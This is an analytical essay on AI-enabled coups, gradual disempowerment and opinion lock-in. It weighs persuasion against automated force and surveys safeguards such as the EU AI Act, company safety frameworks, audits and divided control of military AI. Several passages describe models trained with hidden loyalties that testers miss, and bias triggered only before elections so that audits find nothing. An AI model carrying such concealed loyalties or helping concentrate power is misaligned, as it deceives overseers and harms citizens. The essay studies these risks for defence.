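Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar agree with Hume about the past. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), they write that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this spreads power through society. They think AI that surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy could end this dependence and allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power, including in an established democracy. They thought this would take far more capable AI than existed when they wrote.

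They see three dangers. Leaders could openly replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them, developers could give AI systems a hidden loyalty that testers fail to find, or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves. The first departs most clearly from Hume's argument, because it replaces the people whose opinions used to matter.

Davidson and colleagues give several reasons why a military might buy machines that would help one person break the law. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a legitimate reason to want machines that follow orders. Designers may train the machines to obey both the law and the commander without settling which comes first, and there may be no time to settle it during a war or when one seems close. Today's military AI systems are built to follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping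 them within the law. A military that removed the operators would lose this check on illegal orders, unless somebody had trained the machines to refuse them.

The machines wouldn't have to make up most of the army for a coup to succeed. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough because the other forces didn't intervene. Mature democracies have rarely had coups, since their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A ruler who comes to power with human help also has to keep the helpers content, but Davidson and colleagues point out that a ruler with a loyal AI workforce could replace even close allies afterwards.

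Citizens could also lose their influence over the state without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve people largely because they need them. States have needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which has given them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth, they would also generate much of its tax revenue. If they did the policing, the government would no longer have to worry about angering its police officers' families. They could also replace officials and judges, who can now use their discretion when following the letter of the law would do harm.

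Oil states are the closest existing example, because a government funded by oil needs little from taxpayers. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar puts oil's share of government revenue at roughly 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a well-functioning democracy. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, which would mean today's democracies have some protection. Another possible reason is that 30% isn't very much. If so, a government that got nearly all its revenue from AI would be much less likely to stay democratic.

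Qureshi, the interviewer, objected that pensioners and unemployed people keep the vote even though they don't work. Hadshar agreed that values matter as well as economic usefulness, but didn't want to rely on values, since most people don't live in democracies and AI could change what people value. Pensioners also live in countries that need other people's work. Hadshar doubted that a government would risk much by cancelling an election once machines did the work and the fighting.

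### Removing the causes of collapse

Automated force could also make power last much longer. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine why governments have fallen and whether an institution run by AI systems could avoid falling for the same reasons. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They don't discuss locked-in public opinion, but we can ask how it would affect the causes of governments falling.

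| Cause of past collapses | What AI-run institutions could do | What locked-in opinion could do |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention, such as the defeat of Nazi Germany | Prevent it only if no comparable power exists abroad | Make people fight harder, though they could still lose |
| Ageing, death and succession | Pursue the same goals through AI systems that don't age | Keep people loyal to a party after its leader dies, if each generation learns that loyalty |
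| New technologies that favour new values, as printing favoured Protestantism | Stay too far ahead for any rival to benefit, or stop technological progress | Renew support after each change, with no certainty of success |
| Revolt from within | Replace the soldiers who could start or permit a coup, and overpower everybody else | Remove most people's wish to revolt, but not an ambitious general's |

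It is unclear how much succession matters. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Presumably most dictators lose power for other reasons before old age would remove them. If so, automated force, by preventing coups and revolts, would help a ruler more than a cure for ageing would.

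AI systems' goals might change as they learn about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could store exact copies of its original systems and start them afresh whenever it faced a difficult decision. It could give many copies the same evidence in a different order and have them vote. Less experienced copies could also supervise those that had learned more. An institution that feared change above everything else could even prevent research in philosophy, in case a new argument altered its systems' values. A ruler has no comparable way to keep people loyal, because nobody can restore a general's earlier opinions.

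Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, whereas power concentration need only last for generations to count as durable. They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that the institution already has overwhelming economic and military power, and that people have learned how to make AI systems reliably pursue chosen goals. If people don't learn this, Finnveden and colleagues think AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up in charge. A ruler who had automated the army would then lose power along with everybody else.

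### The case for opinion

Someone has to gain control of automated forces before using them, and in a democracy the lawful way to do that is to win elections. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a head of state has much better AI than any rival. The governing party uses it to win landslides, the government turns its legal powers against opponents, and the head of state eventually dissolves the legislature with little resistance. In another, a popular president replaces government employees with AI systems that put presidential orders first, despite a media outcry and a wave of resignations.

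Public support comes before control of force in both stories. We can't infer from these illustrations how often this would work, but elected leaders have often removed checks on their own power without AI. Davidson and colleagues add that governments seldom use many of their legal powers because they don't have enough staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use those powers to investigate and prosecute opponents much more thoroughly, without passing any new laws.

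Hadshar co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* but gives persuasion and wealth more weight than Davidson does. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Hadshar mainly imagines AI companies and governments gaining power by turning the public against their opponents and making deals with other powerful organisations, rather than by building robot armies. In this scenario, the United States might still hold elections, but parties would choose candidates with the help of AI systems that favoured the companies that made them. Candidates would compete to offer the most generous state payments, and voters who were getting richer would see little reason to complain. Meanwhile, a small group would decide foreign policy and what the country invested in.

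In this scenario, voters could change their minds about any party or candidate without affecting who made the important decisions, so it is not quite opinion lock-in. State payments also replace much of the persuasion that would otherwise be needed, and if the money ran out, voters might start asking who had spent it. But the scenario shows how a small group could hold power without ordering anybody to use force. Other audiences may also matter more than the general public. Hadshar suggests that journalists and the Supreme Court may be more important checks, and is concerned about how they will get and analyse information in ten or 20 years.

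Persuasion could also help an incumbent avoid resistance while resistance is still possible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they think is coming, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. The expectation of very powerful AI might therefore lead to mass movements and serious conflict before the technology arrives.

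If Jedlička is right, an incumbent faces some dangerous years when people realise they are about to lose their bargaining power but can still strike, vote and refuse to serve in the army. Hadshar thinks some of them may even gain power for a while, because AI could take over office work before manual work and make manual workers more valuable. Persuasion would be most useful to an incumbent in those years, and it would only need to maintain support until the machines were ready.

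Persuasion may also cost less than repression. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. A country of 100 million adults would need 250,000 robots to have one for every 400 adults, which is not far from the ratio of police officers to adults in many countries. Running them day and night would cost about $39 billion a year at $18 an hour, or $2.2 billion at $1 an hour. Monthly AI conversations with all 100 million adults would cost $60 million a year, and even the lower robot figure is more than 35 times that.

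The comparison favours persuasion too much, because a conversation doesn't guarantee obedience, and a state with good surveillance could manage with far fewer robots. A government whose economy ran on AI could also easily afford a bill of $2.2 billion. The difference in cost would matter most while robots were still expensive, which is also when the incumbent would most need to avoid resistance.

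Opinion lock-in could also make it harder to correct course than force would, because if the rulers quarrelled or the machines broke down, only people who still wanted change would take the opportunity.

### Gaining, consolidating and keeping power

Both cases are fairly convincing, largely because they are about different times. How much opinion matters relative to force depends on how far the ruler has got in consolidating power and on whether people or machines do the coercing.

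| Stage | People do the coercing | Machines do the coercing |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining power | Opinion matters more, because the ruler needs votes or the cooperation of soldiers | Force may be enough for whoever commands the machines, but opinion influences who that is |
| Consolidating power | Both matter, especially the opinions of soldiers and officials | Force matters more, because the ruler can replace people who refuse |
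| Keeping power for generations | Both matter, and the ruler has to renew loyalty in each generation | Force matters much more, and persuasion is mainly insurance |

A military coup depends heavily on opinion as long as soldiers carry it out. Hadshar notes that a single battalion has sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army concluded that the battalion had already won. In Hume's terms, each soldier obeyed because of what he thought the others believed. A fully automated army would not depend on anyone's guess about who was winning, but a partly automated one could still be vulnerable in this way, since a few machines might be enough if the human soldiers thought resistance was hopeless.

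While a ruler is consolidating power, automation could shrink the group worth persuading to perhaps a few thousand engineers and commanders. A group that small is easier to persuade in some ways, because the ruler can pay its members well and watch them closely. But engineers who understand how the machines work may be harder to fool than the average voter, and a few of them could do a lot of damage.

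The argument that force would matter more than opinion is strongest over generations. Levitsky and Way found that even revolutionary regimes weaken as their founders die. But if a ruler could copy an AI system exactly and its goals stayed fixed, an army run by it would be as obedient after 80 years as on its first day, whatever the public had come to think.

Even once force was automated, the opinions of the few people who commanded the machines would still matter enormously. Hadshar points out that the head of an AI company who took over the world might give everybody the vote out of conviction, but doesn't want anyone to have to find out whether that would happen. The few people in command could also change their minds or fall out with one another. If they relied on AI advisers, whoever trained the advisers might be able to steer a country by persuading half a dozen people.

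### Do persuasion and force replace each other?

Persuasion and force seem to be substitutes in that they achieve similar things, so a ruler who has plenty of one needs less of the other. They also seem to be complements, because each can make the other more effective or reduce the resources it requires.

Suppose half of the public opposes the ruler, and fear of force stops half of those opponents from acting. A quarter of the public then resists. If persuasion halves the opposition, only an eighth resists, a drop of 12.5 percentage points. Now suppose force stops 99.9% of opponents from acting. Then 0.05% of the public resists without the persuasion and 0.025% with it. The same campaign now reduces resistance by only 0.025 percentage points, because so few people would have resisted without it.

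A popular ruler has fewer people to repress and can more easily get a parliament to pay for the machines and an army to accept them. Force can in turn make persuasion easier, because a government that closes opposition newspapers and jails organisers has fewer arguments to answer. In the version of Kunievsky's model with unequal costs, a crackdown that raised a rival's *k* from 10 to 25 would reduce the smallest safe majority from 82% to 70%, if it didn't turn people against the ruler.

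An incumbent would therefore have good reason to use both persuasion and force while building up automated force. Once that force was in place, persuasion would add little in a normal year, but it could still protect the ruler if the machines failed. Suppose the machines and the persuasion each fail in 2% of years, and either alone can keep the ruler in power. A ruler with only one of them has about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years, while a ruler with both has about a 98% chance if the failures are independent. The failures might not be independent, because the same data centres or the same company could run both systems. If a shared fault also disabled both once in 250 years on average, the chance of lasting 50 years would fall to about 80%.

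These failure rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the calculation explains why a ruler with an automated army might keep paying for persuasion, especially at $60 million a year. It also suggests that persuasion and force together could make power last much longer than either alone, even if persuasion seemed unnecessary most of the time.

### Automated force in late 2026

No government can yet control a country with machines alone. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones that can choose and strike targets independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not widely used. Every ruler's force comes mostly from people, so Hume's second premise still holds.

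The United States is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each military service will also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

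Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo from the two officials running the project to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The headquarters would begin operating by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

The new command would still be far from automated coercion. A four-star officer would lead it, its stated purpose is to produce large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons for war, and the memo calls for the services to create robotics careers for their own personnel. But even weapons that need human operators can reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. If one soldier can operate ten armed drones, fewer soldiers have to agree to an unlawful order.

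Congress also has a say, because creating a new combatant command requires legislation. But the officials wrote that if Congress doesn't pass it, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers. Vincent doesn't report how much of the plan could go ahead this way.

International rules are developing more slowly. At the UN, a group of government experts adopted a report on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September, after three years of work. Seven countries then proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. On 21 November, countries meeting in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The talks took place under a weapons convention ratified by 128 countries, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*,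 reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and activists quoted by ABC News also blamed the United States.

Even a binding accord might do little about opinion lock-in or domestic repression. The convention deals with weapons in armed conflict, so an accord under it might not apply to a government that used armed robots to police its own citizens.

Qureshi suggested to Hadshar that militaries adopt new technology too slowly for automation to surprise anyone. Hadshar finds the slowness worrying, because a military that has bought few autonomous systems has little practice checking whom they obey. A war, or the fear of one, could then make it buy many quickly, as the United States built an atomic bomb within a few years because it feared that Germany would get one first. Hadshar would be more comfortable with a steady, moderate pace.

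## What could preserve a society's ability to correct course?

A society can correct course only if people can recognise a bad government, hear from its rivals and remove it. Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers have proposed ways to protect each of these abilities, and ways to postpone decisions that nobody could later undo. Most of the proposals would work better against support that an incumbent has to keep renewing than against beliefs that last on their own. Few would still work under an incumbent who already controls the courts and regulators, so they matter most while rulers still depend on people who can refuse to obey.

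### Laws against manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A system breaks the ban only if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
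4. The decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Most of the persuasion that has worked in experiments would probably be legal under this test. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuade best by supplying many facts, and hearing more facts does not obviously make someone less able to make an informed decision. An assistant that answered every question about electricity bills by explaining world gas prices might count as deceptive, but a regulator would also have to show significant harm. The ban more clearly covers a chatbot that tricks pensioners out of their savings, and it is unclear whether re-electing a government would qualify as significant harm.

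The Act also classifies AI as high-risk if it is meant to influence how people vote. This classification brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, but they do not apply yet. Enforcement is mostly national. Each member state appoints its own authorities and decides to what extent they can fine public bodies, so a government that used AI to manipulate its citizens could have a say in whether anyone punished it.

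Other laws require disclosure. Since October 2025, political advertisements in the EU have had to carry a label naming who paid for them. Many American states require labels on AI-generated election material, although in 2025 a federal judge struck down one of California's laws on deceptive election content because it restricted protected speech. Labels help journalists and rivals trace a campaign, but they may do little to make it less persuasive. Participants in the American, Canadian and Polish election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and many changed their minds anyway. Disclosure would do more against hidden persuasion, but hidden persuasion had almost no effect in the one long experiment that tested it.

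Disclosure rules can also make it harder for rivals to reach people. Google and Meta responded to the European rules by no longer carrying political ads in the EU. A new party that needed to buy attention would lose one of its main ways of doing so, while a government with a chatbot in every school would lose little.

### What AI companies promise

Company rules could stop some persuasion before it reached anyone, and they apply even in countries with no relevant law. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In April 2025 it removed persuasion and said it would deal with the risk through its model rules and usage policies. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), this followed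 a finding that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyber capability, and a break-in at another AI company by an unreleased model. Both concerned hacking, so neither gave OpenAI a particular reason to start tracking persuasion again.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rulebook the company trains its models to follow, has red lines against mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation and eroding people's participation in civic life. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeats a related promise that the company will never deliberately use system messages to make ChatGPT's answers less objective. System messages are instructions OpenAI adds to a conversation, often without the user seeing them.

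OpenAI's extra principles for ChatGPT, such as openness about the rules behind a model's behaviour, have two important gaps. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow them but doesn't require it. It also allows exceptions when it adapts its products to local law, though it promises to be open about significant changes. A government could exploit these exceptions by passing a law about how chatbots must describe it, much as China already regulates chatbots' political answers.

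Google DeepMind still tracks persuasion. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for such a model, partly because it expects manipulation to cause harm slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

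To test for manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) measures people's attitudes and then randomly assigns them to material that doesn't come from AI, a model told to steer them, or a model without that explicit instruction. It then measures their attitudes and behaviour again. The company measures both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of its newest models, includes testing by outsiders and a long assessment of manipulation. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on weapons such as biological agents, but none on manipulation.

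The framework is a poor defence against opinion lock-in because it is mainly about outsiders. Google DeepMind defines misuse as harm by threat actors who use a released or stolen model, and it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders. If a model reached the manipulation threshold, the required safeguards would apply when the company released it to outsiders but not when its own staff used it. Yet people who fear opinion lock-in worry most about executives and officials who are authorised to use the system. The company can also accept more risk if a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, which could lower standards across the industry. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, adds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

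The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It tells Claude to judge legitimacy by asking whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable and the people involved are acting openly. On politics, Claude should give balanced information and normally not share its own opinions on divisive questions.

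This would restore some of the protection that disappears when machines replace soldiers, because the machines could also refuse orders. But Anthropic can retrain Claude, and its constitution doesn't fully cover the models it builds for specialised uses. Political neutrality also has limits, because a model can treat the left and the right identically in every test and still favour whoever is in office or the company that made it.

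### Access for rivals

A society could make sure that rivals can answer an incumbent's persuasion, instead of restricting it. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies. It also recommends that companies share AI for political strategy with the public where this is safe, and otherwise at least with auditors, company employees and representatives of all political parties. If only the president's staff had an AI system that could find every weakness in the constitution, perhaps nobody else would notice those weaknesses in time. Forethought would not share military AI widely, but wants several government bodies to oversee it.

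Having several providers helps only if an incumbent has to win each one over separately. Suppose a country has five AI companies, and each has a 60% chance of giving in when the government demands favourable answers. If they decide independently, the chance that all five give in is about 8%. But if the government can pass one law that covers them all, that chance may be close to the law's chance of passing. Providers in other countries are harder to coerce, which is one reason 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States.

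Several companies sell very capable models today, and anybody can download weaker ones, but it is uncertain whether this competition will continue. OpenAI's *Our principles* pledges to resist letting AI consolidate power "in the hands of the few". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that OpenAI means to do this by giving people access to AI, and that it doesn't present competing providers as an alternative. Under that approach, everybody could have a capable assistant and still depend on one company for it.

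Even with equal access to models, rivals would still have too few listeners, because getting people's attention costs far more than running the AI. British broadcasting rules offer a partial solution. They ban paid political advertising on television but require the main broadcasters to give parties free airtime. A similar rule could require a government chatbot to show the opposition's reply whenever it discussed government policy. But someone would have to decide which parties qualified, and established parties would probably decide in their own favour.

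### Looking for hidden loyalties

Rivals and newspapers that depend on an AI system also need to know that it isn't secretly working for somebody else. Forethought proposes audits in which independent investigators look for hidden goals in a model. Reading the model's answers is not enough to rule these out. If a model favoured the government in one political conversation out of 1,000, an auditor who read 1,000 random political conversations would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one example, and reading 3,000 would raise the chance to 95%. But the auditor would also have to recognise the bias. If the model favoured the government only in the week before an election, tests at any other time would find nothing.

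For this reason, Forethought wants auditors to examine the model's internals, its training data, the code that produced it and that code's change history. It also wants companies to divide training work between teams, so that no executive acting alone could insert a loyalty into the model. After training, companies would store a digital fingerprint of the model in several safe places to reveal any later tampering.

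Outside scrutiny is increasing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include secure on-site work, conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules for publishing the results. This is a step towards the access Forethought describes, but OpenAI invited the assessors and could presumably stop inviting them.

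Even a perfect audit would not flag an open loyalty as a fault. If the law required a company to train its model to support the government, and the company did so openly, auditors would find the model working as intended.

### Removing people from office

An election can remove a government only if enough voters want it to go, so elections alone offer no protection against locked-in opinion. Term limits do more because they remove even a popular leader. The leader's party can put forward a successor, but it then has to transfer people's loyalty to somebody new.

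Leaders who are popular enough can often remove term limits before the limits force them out. El Salvador's constitution barred presidents from serving two terms in a row. In 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party won a large majority in parliament and replaced the judges of the constitutional court. The new judges ruled that he could run again. He won about 85% of the vote in 2024, and parliament abolished presidential term limits the following year. Honduras had tried to make its ban on re-election impossible to amend, but its supreme court set the ban aside in 2015.

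The legal scholar Mila Versteeg and colleagues found that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their final term since 2000 tried to get around term limits and stay in office. Around a third of these attempts failed, usually because of public resistance and seldom because of the courts. If AI persuasion removed that resistance, term limits would lose their main protection.

Sunset clauses make a law or power expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. They put the burden on those who want to keep the power, but a legislature can renew almost anything out of habit. The US Congress attached such clauses to several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, renewed those powers repeatedly, and let some lapse only in 2020.

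A government with a locked-in majority could easily renew its emergency powers unless the law required more than a majority. Suppose 70% of people support those powers and the legislature reflects their views exactly. In Kunievsky's model with *k* at 25, a rival has to spend 1 to bring support down to an even split. If renewal needs two-thirds, the rival has to move support just over three points and spends only about 0.03. A high threshold therefore makes renewal much easier to block, even when a large majority supports it.

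Requiring a large majority to change the rules protects an incumbent whose power continues by default. After 2010, Fidesz put many of its rules into "cardinal laws" that only two-thirds of Hungary's parliament can change. Tisza won just over half the vote in 2026, and could change those laws only because the electoral system turned this into more than two-thirds of the seats. A society that wants to keep its options open should therefore require a large majority to extend a ruler's power but let an ordinary majority take it away.

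Courts and newspapers have a similar weakness, because governments often appoint the judges and buy much of the newspapers' advertising. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires governments to award state advertising by open criteria and publish what they spend. This targets a method Viktor Orbán used against critical broadcasters. Such a rule can work where an outside body like the EU can withhold money, but a large country with no such ties could ignore outside criticism.

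### Keeping force in many hands

All these ways of removing a ruler work only if someone can enforce the result. Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, or several senior officials could have to approve them, perhaps with judges able to veto them. Military systems should come from more than one company, and designers should train them to obey the law. A ruler would then still need several people to agree, as rulers with human armies have.

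No government has adopted the whole scheme, and the countries negotiating in Geneva over autonomous weapons have not agreed to anything binding. Contracts are another option. Forethought argues that they are harder to remove than ordinary policies because a government can't rewrite a contract's terms by itself.

In early 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop terms barring the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its models, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the department. The government could not change Anthropic's terms, but it could put pressure on the company by taking its business elsewhere. Such terms would be a much stronger constraint if all the capable companies insisted on them, although a government might then build its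 own system.

Training machines to obey the law would also be difficult. Forethought concedes that it isn't clear how an AI system should interpret the law when two sides make conflicting claims about it, and many coups involve such a conflict. For example, a president who dissolves parliament usually says the constitution allows it.

### Postponing irreversible decisions

The philosopher William MacAskill is concerned with decisions that could outlast any existing government. He argues that once AI matches human abilities, a country could adopt a constitution and have AI systems enforce it indefinitely. He compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle every dispute about the US Constitution. Other long-lasting decisions could include who gets to settle space, what values people build into new digital minds, and whether people may alter themselves so that they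 can never lose their faith or leave their party. MacAskill thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that AI will start improving itself very rapidly within about ten years. If it does, societies could face many of these decisions close together.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill proposed keeping as many options open as possible. This would mean delaying events that might fix one set of values in place, and encouraging societies to try different ways of living so people can compare the results. His ideal is a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what it values before doing anything irreversible.

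Delaying permanent decisions could help prevent opinion lock-in because most measured effects of persuasion fade. If the law required a second vote after five years, a government that had persuaded 80% of people to support a permanent constitution would have to maintain that support or win it back. A rival would have those five years to point out the constitution's flaws.

Rival countries have sometimes postponed their disputes. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze territorial claims in Antarctica, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming the Moon or other bodies in space. Both remain in force. But countries gave up little by signing them, since nobody could profitably occupy either place. A country that paused its use of AI might fear losing a war to one that didn't.

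A long reflection could also benefit whoever held power while it lasted. If people spent 50 years thinking about their values with the help of one company's AI, they might reach the conclusions the company preferred and believe they had reached them freely. A long reflection therefore helps only if people can hear from rivals of those in power in the meantime.

### Which measures would work?

How well each measure works depends on what kind of support the incumbent has and who does the enforcing.

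| Measure | Against maintained support | Against self-sustaining support | If the incumbent controls enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on persuasion | Strong, because support fades once the persuasion stops | Weak, because people already hold the beliefs | Fails, and may become a weapon |
| Several AI providers and access for rivals | Fairly strong, if people use more than one source | Slow, and mainly effective with the young | Partly survives through foreign and downloaded models |
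| Audits for hidden loyalties | Useful, because they expose biased systems | Weak | Survives only if auditors can publish abroad |
| Term limits | Strong, because the party has to build support for a new leader | Removes the leader but not the party | Often fails |
| Sunset clauses with a high threshold | Strong, because support has to be high on a fixed date | Moderate | Usually fails |
| Divided control of military AI | Keeps removal possible once support falters | Keeps removal possible if beliefs ever change | Survives for a while if nobody can retrain the machines alone |
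| Postponing permanent decisions | Strong, if the delay is longer than the effect lasts | Weak within one generation | May survive as a treaty between countries |

The first column suggests a fairly easy measure, which is a rule that could stop a government's own chatbots from discussing its record in the weeks before a general election. Britain already has a similar convention that limits what civil servants can announce or publicise in that period. In the most favourable version of the monthly calculation, persuasion adds about 17 points to a government's support and 40% of this remains after a month, so about four points would be left after a six-week pause. The pause would achieve less if part of the effect lasted for a year or more, as the longest follow-up of AI persuasion suggests it might.

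Nothing in the table works quickly against self-sustaining support. As in Germany, people may hold on for decades to the values they were taught, although they can still replace their rulers. Schools with independent teachers might prevent self-sustaining support from forming, and would probably work better than trying to undo it later.

The last column is discouraging. 80,000 Hours accepts that people in authority could remove safeguards that became inconvenient. Forethought agrees that the risk is real but gives several reasons to build safeguards anyway. Some can't be removed without another party's consent, and companies, courts or legislators who would lose influence may defend the others. Removing a safeguard is also harder to justify if it imposes little burden. Many leaders may never plan to seize power but would take an easy opportunity, so a safeguard could prevent the attempt even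 if a determined leader could get past it. And since nobody knows who will end up in control, even powerful people have a reason to want limits on everyone.

These replies are convincing for a country where power is still divided, but much less so for one where a single party already controls the legislature, the courts and the AI companies. There, the measures most likely to survive are those the party can't reach, such as AI models already on people's own computers, foreign broadcasters and auditors based abroad.

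Some safeguards could make matters worse. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight of AI companies might prevent a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so. Publicising the danger could also give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or persuade them to act before somebody else does. Measures such as audits and transparency carry less of this risk because they are hard to use for seizing power.

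### Is protected openness a lock-in too?

Anyone who wants to keep a society open has to make some rules hard to change. If a majority could abolish elections by an ordinary vote, a ruler would need to win over the public only once. But a generation that makes elections permanent imposes its values on later generations, including people who might sincerely prefer another system. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because preventing a broader lock-in may require locking in some institutions and ideas.

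Hardly anyone thinks a society should keep the option of bringing back slavery, so openness can't be the only thing that matters. Yet people have also used permanent rules to defend it. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress end the slave trade. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment, which the states never ratified, to stop any later amendment from giving Congress power over slavery in the states. Its supporters were as determined to protect their commitment as abolitionists later were.

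One reply is that rules about how a society decides are different from rules about what it decides. A permanent right to vote lets each generation change taxes, borders, schools and almost everything else, which a permanent ruling party could block. On this view, a ban on slavery protects the process as well as the people it frees, because a society can't correct its mistakes if it silences those who suffer most from them. Enslaved people could not vote, sue or safely publish what was happening to them.

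This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Rules about process always favour some outcomes. For example, a permanent right to free speech disadvantages people who want a religious state that would punish blasphemy. Some commitments worth protecting, such as a ban on torturing animals, also have little to do with process.

Another reply is that a society should weigh the risk of being stuck with a mistake against the risk of abandoning a good rule. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a commitment is wrong, and a 20% chance that a future majority will wrongly drop it if doing so is easy. If both mistakes would be equally bad, the commitment should be hard to reverse. If a tax rate has a 40% chance of being wrong, it should be easy to change. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a society can reasonably entrench its ban on slavery without entrenching its budget.

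Easier persuasion strengthens the case for entrenching good rules, because somebody is more likely to talk a majority out of them. But an incumbent can use the same argument to protect a bad rule. Slaveholders, for example, would have thought slavery very unlikely to be wrong. Confidence that a rule is right is therefore not enough to justify entrenching it. A better test is whether the people it disadvantages have had a real chance to argue against it. This test would easily allow a society to entrench a ban on slavery, but never slavery itself.

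Rules can also be made very hard, but not impossible, to change. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would affect human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. But under another article, the constitution will cease to apply once the German people freely adopt a new one. Lawyers disagree about whether a new constitution could drop the protected principles. A demanding procedure of this kind, perhaps with two votes ten years apart, would let later generations change protected rules, but would require a persuader to hold public support for a decade.

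Even with these replies, protected openness isn't neutral, and its defenders have to admit that they are choosing some values for people who don't exist yet. But a society that stays open by mistake can still decide to close, while closing by mistake may be irreversible.

### Turning the rules against the opposition

Restrictions on persuasion are dangerous because somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation. Governments have often used rules about falsehood against their critics. Singapore's 2019 law lets ministers order people to attach corrections to false statements online, and the first order went to a member of an opposition party who had criticised state investments. In 2022 Russia made spreading "false information" about its army punishable by up to 15 years in prison. An incumbent could similarly use a rule against manipulation to restrict a rival's chatbot while exempting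 its own as a public information service.

Company rules can unintentionally favor a government over its rivals. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its models for political campaigning or lobbying. A rival whose whole purpose is to campaign loses access to some of the best AI, while a government could use it to explain a new pension policy to millions of people and say that it isn't campaigning.

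Even a rule that everyone obeys may help whoever is ahead. In Kunievsky's model, a ban that raises the cost of persuasion for both sides protects smaller majorities from challenge, just as a crackdown on the rival does. If a rival could previously have afforded to challenge a government with 75% support, the ban could make that government safe without it persuading anyone else.

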